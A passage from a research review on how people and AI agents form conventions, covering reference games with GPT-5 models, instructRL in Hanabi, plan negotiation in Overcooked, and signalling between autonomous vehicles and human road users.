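Long messages take people time to type and read, but GPT-5 has no such reason to be brief. This probably explains why the machine pairs still used 56 words at the end. Vaduguru and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since they found that models learn to be brief when training rewards short, successful messages. But it cannot fully explain the mixed pairs' results, because they remained inaccurate when their messages were as short as people's.

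Jones and colleagues suggest that people and GPT-5 also interpret the pictures differently. If a person sees a dancer in a picture and the model interprets it as a runner, a short name will mislead the partner even if it sounds natural. Such mismatches should be rarer between two people or two copies of a model.

Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, gave four freely downloadable models messages from recorded human games and asked which of twelve tangrams each message described. Without any history, the models did only slightly better than the 8 per cent expected from guessing, whereas people who had not played the games did fairly well from the start. When the models could see the earlier messages from the same game, with the correct answers, they reached about 80 per cent. With messages from other games, they reached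 only 30 to 50 per cent. They also did poorly when the history came from the right game but left out the figure in question. The models could learn a group's names one at a time, but could seldom work out what a new one referred to. The models and people often found different messages difficult.

People also find more resemblances in a tangram than models do. *SceneGram* (2025) reports that people described one shape as a crab, a sink or a spaceship, and that models' descriptions lacked this variety. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of people and Qwen models settled on a description of a single tangram. About 80 per cent of the resulting descriptions were analogies when machines made up an eighth of the group, compared with 5 per cent when they made up three quarters.

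A model that describes a figure as triangles may still be able to see a dancer in it, and GPT-5 readily produced analogies when told to. A more direct test would be to ask people and models separately what each figure looks like, then check whether mixed pairs fail most often on the figures where the answers differ.

People may also write differently to a partner they think is a machine. In the first experiment, 83 per cent of those playing with GPT-5 thought it was an AI, and people wrote longer messages to it than to one another. In interviews for *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), seven computer science students said they were more explicit with an AI tutor because they expected a human tutor to infer more. Three said they did the opposite, and 14 noticed no difference in their behaviour.

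In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people and GPT-4.1 solved puzzles with patterned pieces. When the partners could not see the same board, people tended to give exact coordinates. They also tended to adopt the model's convention of referring to the pieces by identification numbers, apparently to make sure it understood them. Even so, the pairs did not become more accurate from one puzzle to the next.

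People do not always treat machines differently from people. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes three experiments in which people gave more redundant descriptions to a partner who did the same, and the effect did not detectably differ between human and computer partners. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that people at first resisted wording from partners they believed were machines.

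The second experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that such beliefs are not the main problem. With the humanlike prompt, 59 per cent of people took GPT-5 for a person, which is no better than guessing, yet the mixed pairs still did badly. This evidence is imperfect because the researchers asked about this only after the game, so some participants may have started out believing they had a human partner and changed their minds when the game went wrong.

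### A conflicting result with baskets

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that even machine pairs failed to form conventions. The study used GPT-5.2. Directors described 12 baskets in order, and matchers picked them out from a set of 18. Partners could exchange as many typed messages as they liked, and they kept the same roles for all four rounds.

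| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy, round 1 to round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% to over 90% |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four at the start, with no improvement |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% at first, then falling by about 15 points a round |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% to 77% |

In the first round, machine pairs used about three times as many words as human pairs, and they did not use fewer in later rounds. Pairs with a human director and a machine matcher used the most words. In one game, the person began to mention a rabbit-shaped basket's feet after a question from GPT-5.2 about whether it had little feet. By the last round, the person had shortened the description to "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2's reply confirmed the choice but again mentioned the red eyes, which the person had dropped.

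Because the roles were fixed, this study shows more clearly than Jones and colleagues' study what happens when the machine does the describing. Human matchers sometimes asked questions at first and then seemed to give up. Accuracy fell partly for reasons that had little to do with names. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described one that the matcher had already placed.

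The two studies agree that mixed pairs do worse than human pairs. They disagree about machine pairs, and their designs differed in many ways:

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets among 18 |
| Roles | swapped every turn | fixed |
| Communication | one message, then a choice | free conversation |
| Feedback | after each choice | after each round of 12 |
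| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, no reasoning |
| Pictures from earlier rounds | kept in the model's input | removed |
| Default instructions to the model | same as for people | included advice to be concise but informative |

Zeng and Jones later tried to explain the disagreement together, in the study that found GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 stay wordy unless explicitly told to shorten their messages. They concluded that the difference in prompts was responsible. But the original results hardly differed on length, since GPT-5's descriptions did not get much shorter under the default prompt either. The results differed mainly on accuracy, and the prompts do not explain that difference. Machine pairs in the joint study were highly accurate with both prompts, including one modelled on the prompt from the original basket experiment.

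A more likely cause is that the model in the original basket experiment could not see pictures from earlier rounds. Its input included everything the partners had written, so it could reread a phrase like "the tall round basket" but could not check which basket it had referred to. The joint study kept the earlier pictures and marked which choices had been right, so old descriptions stayed connected to particular baskets. However, the researchers did not test this change on its own.

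Step-by-step reasoning may also matter. Zeng and colleagues turned it off for GPT-5.2 in the main experiment to keep its replies quick. In small follow-up tests with low, medium and high reasoning, machine pairs scored 92, 92 and 100 per cent in the fourth round, compared with 77 per cent in the main experiment. These results are only suggestive, because they ran each test at most twice and a single basket is worth 8 points.

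The same follow-ups paired GPT-5.2 with models from other companies. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50 per cent by the fourth round, whichever model was the director. With Claude Opus 4.5, it was 8 per cent when GPT-5.2 directed and 63 per cent when Claude did. These tests were just as small, and the pairs with Claude did badly from the first round, which suggests some further problem. But one would expect different models to do poorly together if machine pairs do well mainly because both partners are copies of the same model.

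### Later models and other participants

Research on newer models has mostly not included people. In the joint study, pairs of GPT-5.5 models given the explicit prompt used 59 words to describe all 12 baskets in the first round and 33 in the fifth. They settled on labels such as "rect picnic" and chose correctly 97.5 per cent of the time in the final round. Zeng and colleagues caution that two copies of a model may accept each other's labels more readily than two different partners would, and that a very short label can hinder a partner who sees the object differently. They did not test the labels with people.

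Other comparisons of machine pairs have been less favourable. *TRACE* (2026) cites several studies that found systematic failures to shorten references or form conventions, including Zhao and Conwell's *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (2025), which tested five models.

The results for mixed pairs in these reference games come from GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, two closely related models that are no longer the newest. A model from another company, or one that has practiced with human partners, might do better.

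Zeng and colleagues recruited paid online workers with an average age of 47, and their mixed pairs also did badly, so the problem is not limited to students. But both experiments paired people with a new partner for a single session. Someone who has worked with the same chat model for months may know which descriptions it tends to misread, and might choose names accordingly.

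## Experiments in which the convention is stated in words

In the reference games, partners had to build up shared names one trial at a time. People can avoid much of this work by saying beforehand what they will do. Lewis listed agreement first among his three sources of the expectation that supports a convention. Two friends whose calls keep dropping, for example, need to agree only once that the original caller will ring back. In experiments with machines, such a statement may be given to the machine during its training, to the person before a game, or to both in conversation.

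### The Say-Select game

Hu and Sadigh (2023) begin *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* with a small game called Say-Select. Alice and Bob have five numbered balls. Some are worth +1 and the rest −1, and only Alice can see which. On each turn she says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks a ball or quits, which ends the game. When he picks a ball, the pair earns its value, and the ball goes back on the table worth −1.

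The natural way to play is for Alice to name a good ball and Bob to pick it. When no good balls remain, she repeats her last number. Bob knows that this ball has just turned bad, so he quits. But he could also pick ball 4 whenever Alice says 1, and ball 2 whenever she says 5, as long as she knows his code. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match five numbers with five balls, and all of them earn the pair the same reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can learn any of these codes. Nothing in the payoffs connects the word "three" with ball 3, so an agent needs some knowledge of ordinary language to find the code a person would expect.

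### How instructRL uses an instruction

Hu and Sadigh's method, instructRL, takes this knowledge from a language model. Someone first writes an instruction for Bob: "I should select the same number as my partner." On each turn, a simple program describes Alice's latest message in words and adds "So I should select". The language model, here the freely available GPT-J, then gives a probability p to each continuation, from "0" for quitting to "5" for the fifth ball.

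These probabilities are not enough to play well. The description covers only Alice's latest number, so the language model cannot notice a repeat. Bob has to learn when to quit from the reward, which he does by Q-learning. In this method, the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation, and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Under instructRL, it takes the action that maximises

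Q + λ log p

where λ is the weight of the instruction, set at 0.25 in this game. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted Q value of its next action, which it picks by the same rule. The λ term influences only the choice of action and never becomes part of Q, so Q remains an estimate of real reward.

In an example with invented numbers, Alice has just said 3, and the language model gives ball 3 a probability of 0.60 and each of the other five options 0.08.

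| | Ball 3 | Each other ball | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ log p | −0.13 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Q early in training, first time Alice says 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Q + λ log p | 0.07 | −0.43 | −0.63 |
| Q later in training, when Alice repeats 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Q + λ log p | −1.13 | −1.63 | −0.63 |

Bob would at first be indifferent between the five balls if he went by Q alone, so the instruction breaks the tie in favour of ball 3. Alice, who learns without any instruction, then discovers that saying 3 gets Bob to pick ball 3. She starts to say it when ball 3 is good, and Bob's estimate for that choice rises. When she repeats the number, the instruction still favours ball 3, but the expected loss of a point outweighs it and Bob quits. In Hu and Sadigh's experiment, all ten training runs reached the natural policy.

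They also made a version for PPO, a method that adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. Training reduces

the sum, over all steps, of −log π(a | s) × A + λ × KL(π, p)

where π is the policy and A, the advantage, is how much more reward the action brings than the agent's average in that situation. The first term makes better-than-average actions more likely. The second is a penalty for departing from the language model's preferences, much like the one that kept the captioning network close to ordinary English. Both versions resemble observationally augmented self-play, with a sentence in place of the group's records.

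### Colour-based and rank-based hinting

Experienced Hanabi players often use colour hints and rank hints for different purposes. In the colour-based convention, a colour hint means the partner should play the card, and a rank hint means they should save it. The rank-based convention swaps these meanings. Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for each convention. Under the colour version, the agent should play the specific cards whose colour its partner names, and may hint a colour itself after any other action by the partner. The rank version is the same, with rank in place of colour.

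The language model, GPT-3.5, could not have handled a full description of a Hanabi position, so the researchers described only the partner's last action. They then asked whether the agent should take a given action, such as playing the card at position B. They stored the yes-or-no answers to 3,852 such questions for each instruction before training began, so the language model took no part in the games. In the Q-learning version, a "yes" at first gave an action an advantage of 0.15 over a "no". The researchers halved this advantage every 50,000 batches of games until it was below 0.01. By then the agents had settled on a convention that the game's own reward was enough to sustain. Lerer and Peysakhovich had proposed the same safeguard for their method.

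The language model's task required very little knowledge of Hanabi. A short set of hand-written rules gave the same answers to all 3,852 questions. With simplified instructions, the model got about 3 per cent of the answers wrong, but the resulting agents scored within 0.1 points of the usual average when paired with the original ones. Flipping 10 to 15 per cent of the answers at random did no noticeable harm either. A programmer could therefore have produced the same agents without a language model. The practical advantage of an instruction in words is that a human partner can read it too.

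All the agents started from a level-1 off-belief agent, which uses both kinds of hint and relies on their literal content. After further training, plain Q-learning agents averaged 23.96 points with their own copies, colour-instructed agents 23.78 and rank-instructed agents 23.92. With agents from other runs of the same method, all three averaged about 23.8. The PPO versions scored between 24.1 and 24.3. Following an instruction barely affected the scores. Separate runs agreed with one another even without an instruction, probably because they started from the same agent, so the instruction determined which convention they agreed on.

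Agents with similar scores might play identically, so Hu and Sadigh also examined the agents' behaviour. Over 1,000 games, they counted which action followed each kind of hint. The plain agent used both colour and rank hints to get cards played, while the instructed agents strongly favoured the kind named in their instruction. Because a card played after a hint may have nothing to do with that hint, the researchers also checked what the agents knew about each card when they played it. The agents knew something about the card at least 98 per cent of the time, and the instructed agents relied much more on the property named in their instruction.

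All the agents also concentrated on hinting at and playing their newest cards, a habit that is in neither instruction. Someone who reads an agent's instruction therefore learns only part of how it plays.

### The test with ten people

Each of ten people played one game with the plain Q-learning agent, one with an instructed agent without seeing its instruction, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. The order was random. A game in which the pair lost all three lives counted as zero, so the average for the remaining games follows from the published figures:

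| Agent | Average score | Games lost | Average score in games not lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Pairs that kept at least one life did about equally well in all three conditions. Nearly all of the difference between conditions comes from how often pairs lost all three lives, as one would expect if people played cards that the agent meant them to save, or the reverse.

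Agents trained to follow an instruction were better partners for people only when the people knew the instruction, and so knew what the agent's hints meant and how it would interpret theirs. When the instruction was hidden, these agents did no better than the agent trained without one. On a seven-point scale, people gave an average of 6.2 to the statement that the instruction helped them collaborate. They also found the instructed agents more predictable and easier to understand after reading the instruction, although the agents' policies were the same.

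These effect sizes are very uncertain because the experiment had ten people and one game per condition, with standard errors between two and three and a half points. A more serious gap is that nobody received a description of the plain agent's strategy. Telling people that it uses either kind of hint to mark playable cards, usually the newest card, might have helped them as well. Without that condition, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of knowing a partner's convention from the benefit of having a partner whose convention is simple enough to describe.

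The random order may also have lowered the score when the instructions were hidden. A person who had just read that colour hints mean "play" might have wrongly applied that rule to the rank-based agent.

The published scores combine the colour-based and rank-based agents, which may not be equally easy for people. In the online games that Fukushima and Puphal analysed, players who acted immediately on a rank hint failed 20.1 percentage points less often than expected from the hint's literal content. The reduction was about twice as large for colour hints. People from that community already read more into a colour hint than into a rank hint, so they might need less explanation of a colour-based agent.

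### Stating a convention after training

InstructRL requires a new round of training for each instruction. Instructing an already trained agent would be more convenient, so in an appendix Hu and Sadigh added λ log p to the finished Q values of the plain Q-learning agent and paired it with the instructed agents. Its average score with the rank-based agent rose from 21.13 to 21.30 at best, and with the colour-based agent from 21.86 to 22.04. Its score with copies of itself fell steadily as λ increased. The useful range of λ was so narrow that finding it would take a large number of games.

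A likely reason is that the Q values came from games with a partner who used both kinds of hint. The added term changes which action the agent prefers, but its estimates of what will follow are still based on play with the old partner. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Teammate Adaptation with Language-assisted Progressive Intention Alignment*, address the same problem with TALP, a system that starts with expectations drawn from language and revises them based on the teammate's actions. They report that TALP can identify the teammate's intention within a single episode.

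Researchers can also use a language model as the player and describe the convention in its prompt. Dizdarević and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, which played Hanabi with programs trained to imitate members of the online community. They gave it either the game state alone or the game state and a description of the community's conventions.

| | Without the conventions | With the conventions |
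|---|---|---|
| Two players, average score | 5.43 | 9.91 |
| Three players, average score | 14.38 | 14.62 |

The description helped in the two-player game, but the median score was zero with or without it, so at least half the games still scored nothing. A level-4 off-belief agent, which had neither a description of the conventions nor any human data, averaged 21.04 with the same two-player partners. DeepSeek-R1 evidently could not apply the written conventions reliably. The test was limited to 100 games, and later models might do better. The test also reverses the roles in Hu and Sadigh's human experiment, since here the machine had to learn its partner's convention from a text.

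### Agreeing on roles before play

People and machines can also work out a convention together. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Human-AI Coordination via Preparatory Language-Based Convention*, had people and an AI partner agree on a plan before playing Overcooked. They use "convention" to mean a detailed list of who does what in a particular kitchen. This is narrower than Lewis's definition, but the plan solves the same kind of problem, since a different division of work would often serve as well.

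In the HAPLAN method, the person first states a preference, such as delivering soup rather than fetching onions. ChatGPT then draws up the plan in several separate sessions, each with its own prompt. It extracts the key points of the request in the first session and divides the work between the person and the AI in the second. In later sessions, it chooses which onion supply or plate to use, estimates how long each job takes and puts the jobs in order. The person reviews the plan, and if they object, the process starts again with the requested changes. To carry out its part, the AI uses two skills, fetching and delivering, which it learned by imitating about 50 human demonstrations of each.

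Splitting the planning across separate sessions made it considerably more accurate. When the request was for the AI to put ingredients only in the first pot, a single session never produced a correct plan. Separate sessions succeeded 60 per cent of the time when the researchers divided the problem into four parts, and 90 per cent when they divided it into five. On simpler requests, a single session sometimes did just as well.

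Twelve volunteers with little experience of the game then played three rounds in each of five kitchens, with HAPLAN and with three agents trained on varied sets of partners. The table compares HAPLAN's average scores with those of the best of the other three agents.

| Kitchen | Round 1, best rival | Round 1, HAPLAN | Round 3, best rival | Round 3, HAPLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circle | 140 | 138 | 160 | 168 |
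| Asymmetric Advantages | 350 | 338 | 368 | 384 |
| Soup Coordination | 192 | 192 | 198 | 214 |
| Distant Tomato | 330 | 324 | 352 | 370 |
| Many Orders | 340 | 349 | 376 | 414 |

In the first round, agreeing on a plan gave no clear advantage. By the third, HAPLAN led in every kitchen by 4 to 10 per cent. Guan and colleagues report an average improvement of 15 per cent, which is closer to HAPLAN's lead over Fictitious Co-Play, the weakest rival in four of the five kitchens.

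The improvement over rounds suggests that people used the conversation to revise plans they had tried. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, one volunteer first gave each cook a separate pot, and found that delivering was quick for a person but slow for the AI. The volunteer then asked the AI to supply the onions and took over delivery, but waited a long time for soup to cook. In the next version, the volunteer added an onion before going to deliver. A first agreement can therefore be poor even when both sides understand and follow it.

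However, only people paired with HAPLAN could talk to the AI before each round. Stopping to plan might have helped people with any partner, even one that could not receive the plan. The comparison would have been fairer if people had also written down a plan before playing with the other agents.

### Talking during a task

In Guan and colleagues' experiment, all the talking took place between rounds, so it could not slow down the cooking. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) examined conversation during a real-time task that people shared with a language-model agent. Teams performed worse when both sides could send messages, and most participants thought talking added to their burden.

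Timing also made little difference to how much talk helped in a slower game. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2. In each round, both players earn 30 points if they both cooperate and 17 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 37 and the other earns nothing. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

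Defecting always earns more points in a single round, so a coordination problem arises only when the game is repeated. Suppose a partner either cooperates until the other player defects, or defects every time. With the first kind of partner, a player who follows the same cooperative rule expects 5 × 30 = 150 points, and one who always defects expects 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. With the second kind, the cooperative rule yields 4 × 17 = 68 and constant defection 5 × 17 = 85. Both cooperation and defection can therefore be equilibria. If p is the probability that the partner is of the first kind, cooperating is better when 150p + 68(1 − p) exceeds 105p + 85(1 − p), or when p is above about 27 per cent.

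People who could not talk to GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. When they could chat with it once before each game, for up to three minutes, they cooperated in 84 per cent. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85 per cent. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about nine games out of ten or more, with or without a chat. Chatting therefore mainly changed what people did, presumably by changing what they expected of the machine. Experience had a similar but slower effect. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three.

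About one in five statements people made before a game set out an explicit rule for playing it. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish defection only about half the time. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, although this difference was only borderline significant. Anwar and Georgalos did not test pairs of people without chat, so the experiment cannot show whether chat increases cooperation more with a machine than with a person.

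People also negotiate with AI agents when they share a piece of work. In the field experiments reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), teams produced advertisements, and partners divided the tasks with messages such as "Let's divide this up". Directive messages about the task were associated with better performance in mixed teams, while friendly conversation was associated with higher productivity in human teams. These are only correlations, since more capable participants may have given clearer directions.

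An explicit agreement can also make a team slower to act. *TextCraft* (2026) compares teams of language models in a strategy game where allies run separate economies and armies. Each team that could chat played a silent team of the same two models. Chat hurt the strongest team, because its members spent time agreeing and then kept to an expensive, slow plan while the silent team built and attacked. A team of intermediate strength kept its messages to what mattered immediately. No people took part, but a person who has negotiated a plan with a machine could face the same difficulty if circumstances change and neither side proposes dropping the plan.

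## Experiments on yielding and vehicle signals

Strangers who meet on the road cannot first agree on a rule in words. A driver who reaches a crossing at the same moment as a driverless car has to judge from its movements, and perhaps its lights, whether it will wait. Engineers have designed many signals for this purpose, but *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes one that nobody designed. A simulated car backed up slightly at a crossing to get a human driver to go first, although its software contained no model of communication.

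### A car that backs up

Planning programs for driverless cars traditionally predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes in detail a newer planner that also accounts for how human drivers react to what the driverless car does.

The researchers first recorded one person driving in a simulator. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The resulting reward depends on staying on the road, keeping to the middle of a lane, pointing along the road, driving near the speed limit and avoiding other cars. For each plan the car considers, the planner uses this reward to work out the driver's best reply. The car then chooses

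the plan u that maximises R(u, h(u))

where h(u) is the driver's best reply to plan u, and R is the car's own reward. It carries out only the first step of the plan before planning again. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game.

An invented example shows how backing up can result. Suppose the car backs up by b metres, the driver moves off at h metres per second, and the driver's reward is 2(1 + b)h − h². The driver's best speed is then h = 1 + b, so the driver starts faster the further the car reverses. The car's reward is h − b², which rises with the driver's speed and falls with the distance reversed. A planner that accounts for the driver's response maximises 1 + b − b² and backs up half a metre, whereas one that treats the driver's speed as fixed never reverses, because reversing would only lower its reward.

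Real driving has no such simple formula for the reply, so the planner calculates how the reply shifts when the plan changes a little. At the driver's best reply, the slope of the driver's reward is zero, and it must still be zero after the shift. This gives the rate of change as

−(∂²R′/∂h∂u) ÷ (∂²R′/∂h²)

where R′ is the driver's reward. In the example, with b as the plan, this is −2 ÷ −2 = 1, so each extra metre of reversing adds 1 metre per second.

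Anca Dragan, one of the researchers, explained the real result in Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016). The driving data came from a highway, where people tend to speed up when they have more space. The planner applied the same pattern at the crossing, which surprised the researchers.

Ten licensed drivers then tried the simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. In one condition the autonomous car had an ordinary driving reward, and in the other it also had a reward for affecting the person in a particular way. When the car had the extra reward, people slowed down as it merged in front of them and moved aside when it blocked two lanes, and significantly more of them went first at the crossing.

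However, the car with the ordinary reward usually crossed first. The study therefore shows that a car can successfully give up its turn, but not that backing up works better than standing still. A third condition in which the car waited without backing up would have tested this. The real drivers also didn't respond exactly as the model predicted, and each met only one car at a time.

The experiment did not require a convention, because a driver only had to see the gap widen. The planner's model of the driver also includes no beliefs about what reversing means. Backing up would become a convention if drivers went because they expected a reversing car to wait, and cars reversed because their planners predicted that drivers would go. There would also have to be an alternative signal, such as flashing the headlights. This could be tested by shrinking the movement until it no longer made crossing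 any safer. If experienced drivers still went when the car reversed only ten centimetres, and newcomers did not, the signal would depend on shared expectations.

A movement can also have more than one purpose. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes an autonomous car that gets extra reward for reducing its uncertainty about the human driver of another car. It inches forward at a crossing to test whether it can go, since an attentive driver will react and a distracted one may not. But the driver could easily take this as a claim to go first.

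Influencing people does not always benefit them. Drivers who brake because a car has cut in would usually prefer that it hadn't, so a practice of cutting in and braking would fail Lewis's fourth clause even if it were stable. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a penalty for inconveniencing the human driver. In its simulations, a more courteous car left a larger gap when merging and let oncoming traffic pass before turning left.

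### The pedestrian–vehicle game

Sadigh's planner relied on a model of one driver. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for patterns in 3,456 games between people, each lasting about six seconds. One player controlled a pedestrian on a screen and the other controlled a vehicle on a path that crossed the pedestrian's. Each player could only speed up or slow down, using two keys.

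Each player starts with 50 points and loses 50/3 (about 16.7) for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 points are gone. The first player to cross earns another 50. If they collide, both lose these points, and the vehicle scores −100 and the pedestrian −150.

In a game with no initial advantage, the pedestrian starts 15 metres from the crossing point at 1.5 metres per second. The vehicle starts 30 metres away at 3 metres per second. If neither changes speed, they collide after about 10 seconds. If the pedestrian speeds up for one second, reaching the maximum of 3 metres per second, and the vehicle keeps its speed, the pedestrian is across in about six seconds. The vehicle is then still more than 11 metres from the crossing point. The pedestrian scores 50 − 16.7 + 50 = 83.3, and the vehicle scores 50.

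The table gives the scores for all four combinations of these two choices, with the pedestrian's first.

| | Vehicle speeds up for 1 second | Vehicle keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian speeds up for 1 second | −150, −100 | 83.3, 50 |
| Pedestrian keeps its speed | 50, 83.3 | −150, −100 |

The game has two equilibria, one where the pedestrian goes first and one where the vehicle does. Unlike the drivers on the unmarked road, these players have to do different things, and each would rather go first. In the real game they can also change their minds. If both speed up for a second and the vehicle then brakes for a second, the pedestrian still scores 83.3, but the vehicle scores only 16.7.

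The 96 participants played in groups of three. Each played 72 games with the other two people and 36 with a programmed opponent, without knowing which was which. Yang and colleagues then sorted the games between people by joint score and identified three principles by comparing the high-scoring games with the low-scoring ones.

**A predictable outcome.** In good games, it soon becomes clear who will go first. To measure this, the researchers trained a small neural network on the recorded games. From the last second of movement, it estimates the probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, that the vehicle does, and that they collide. The uncertainty at that moment is the entropy

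−Σ p log₂ p

summed over the three outcomes. If all three are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 0.57. The researchers add up the entropy over the whole game, and a total of 5.27 roughly separates the best games from the rest. In a game of typical length, that corresponds to an average of about 0.85 bits.

**Complementary willingness to yield.** One player should press ahead while the other gives way. The measure is social value orientation, an angle that represents how much weight a player gives to the other's reward:

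angle = arctan(reward to the other ÷ reward to oneself)

An angle of zero degrees is entirely selfish and 90 is entirely altruistic. Yang and colleagues calculate the rewards from the players' speeds. If one player's ratio is 1/3 and the other's is 3, their angles are about 18 and 72 degrees, which add up to 90. The sum is about 37 if both players press ahead with a ratio of 1/3, and about 143 if both hold back with a ratio of 3. In the best games, the sum quickly settled near 90.

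The measure has two weaknesses. A player may be slow because of hesitation rather than generosity, and the angles of two players at 45 degrees also add up to 90, although neither has given way.

**Respect for the party with the advantage.** The player who starts closer or faster usually goes first. When starting conditions are equal, the vehicle goes first more often, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its smaller collision penalty. This principle comes closest to a convention because both players can see the difference that decides who goes first. The opposite rule would also prevent collisions, though it would waste time.

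### Tests with language models and people

The researchers next tested five language models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. They picked 6,924 moments from the human games and let each model take over one player for two seconds, setting a new target speed every half second. The other player repeated its recorded movements. The outcome network then estimated how likely the model was to collide or go first.

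When given a plain description of the game, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama ran a higher risk of collision than people did, but did not go first more often. Doubao went first more often but also took more risk, while GPT was safer but too hesitant. Asking the models to infer the other player's intentions did not help. Telling them to put safety first reduced collisions but made them overcautious.

A prompt based on the three principles worked better. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a lower collision risk than people and went first about as often. Doubao went first more often than people without a higher collision risk. GPT still hesitated, but less than with the other prompts.

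However, the prompt for these models also listed both players' angles and the total entropy so far at each step, whereas the other prompts listed only positions, speeds and arrival times. The entropy came from the same network that estimated the collision risk. Part of the improvement may therefore come from access to a forecast based on human games rather than from the principles.

The language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each of four prompts. Twenty-four new participants played 18 games with each network. The participants believed the pairings worked as in the first experiment. Yang and colleagues report the results as ratios, but human pairs scored about 83 points per game according to their list of individual scores, and the other totals can be calculated from that figure.

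| Players | Approximate joint score per game |
|---|---|
| Person and network, plain prompt | 30 |
| Person and network, prompt to infer intentions | 79 |
| Two people | 83 |
| Person and network, safety-first prompt | 106 |
| Person and network, three principles | 119 |

The three principles produced a gain of 43 per cent over human pairs. The safety-first prompt produced nearly two thirds of that gain, so much of the advantage may come from caution. Most of the gain with the three principles went to the people, who averaged 68 points with the network, compared with about 41 when they played each other. The network averaged about 51.

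The size of the gain also depends on the penalties. A pair that scores 120 in nine games out of ten and collides in the tenth averages 83, because the two players together lose 250 points in a collision. Avoiding a few collisions can therefore raise the average considerably. The researchers also paid people in the first experiment according to their rank, which rewarded them for beating others rather than for a high joint score.

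Yang and colleagues also trained networks to imitate the recorded players directly. In games between programs, none did as well as the network based on the three principles. A network trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, probably because it had no examples of players recovering from a bad start. When each network played a copy of itself, leaving out the third principle lowered the score. Two identical agents need some visible difference to take different roles, much as Other-Play needs one lever that differs from the rest.

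In the game, the pedestrian loses one and a half times as much as the vehicle in a collision, but on a real street the pedestrian may die and the driver be unhurt. If vehicles learned to be more assertive because they have less to lose, they could violate a pedestrian's legal right of way. A real street also has more than two road users, and people there may not see every position and speed clearly or get dozens of harmless practice rounds.

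The experiment shows that a program can coordinate with people in a fast, continuous task without exchanging messages. But its participants may share habits that people elsewhere lack. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) note in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* that research on driving norms and implicit communication in different cultures is still limited.

### Displays on the outside of the vehicle

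A vehicle can also signal explicitly through an external human–machine interface, or external display, which can use lights, text, symbols or sound to show other road users what the vehicle is about to do. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which displays affected where pedestrians looked and how fast they reacted. The displays also led pedestrians to start crossing sooner and made them more willing to interact with the vehicle.

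A quicker start is an improvement only if the car is stopping, so it doesn't prove that people have understood the signal. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) proposes measuring understanding directly. It says a signal should be unambiguous to someone seeing it for the first time, yet it scores a display by the percentage of pedestrians who understand it after nine encounters. The number nine comes from an earlier study's data.

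A display that must be clear at first sight has to draw on something people already know, such as written words, which exclude young children and people who can't read the language. If people can take nine encounters to learn the display, it can use an arbitrary light pattern, as long as they keep seeing the same one. If five manufacturers each used their own pattern, a pedestrian might need 45 encounters to learn them all, and more if one maker's signal for "stopping" looked like another's for "starting".

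Nine encounters may be enough to learn what a display means, but they give little evidence of how reliable it is. A standard cautious estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After nine correct signals out of nine, the estimated chance that the next will be correct is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. That is too low to justify stepping in front of a car, so pedestrians have to rely on assurances from regulators or manufacturers, or keep watching the car itself.

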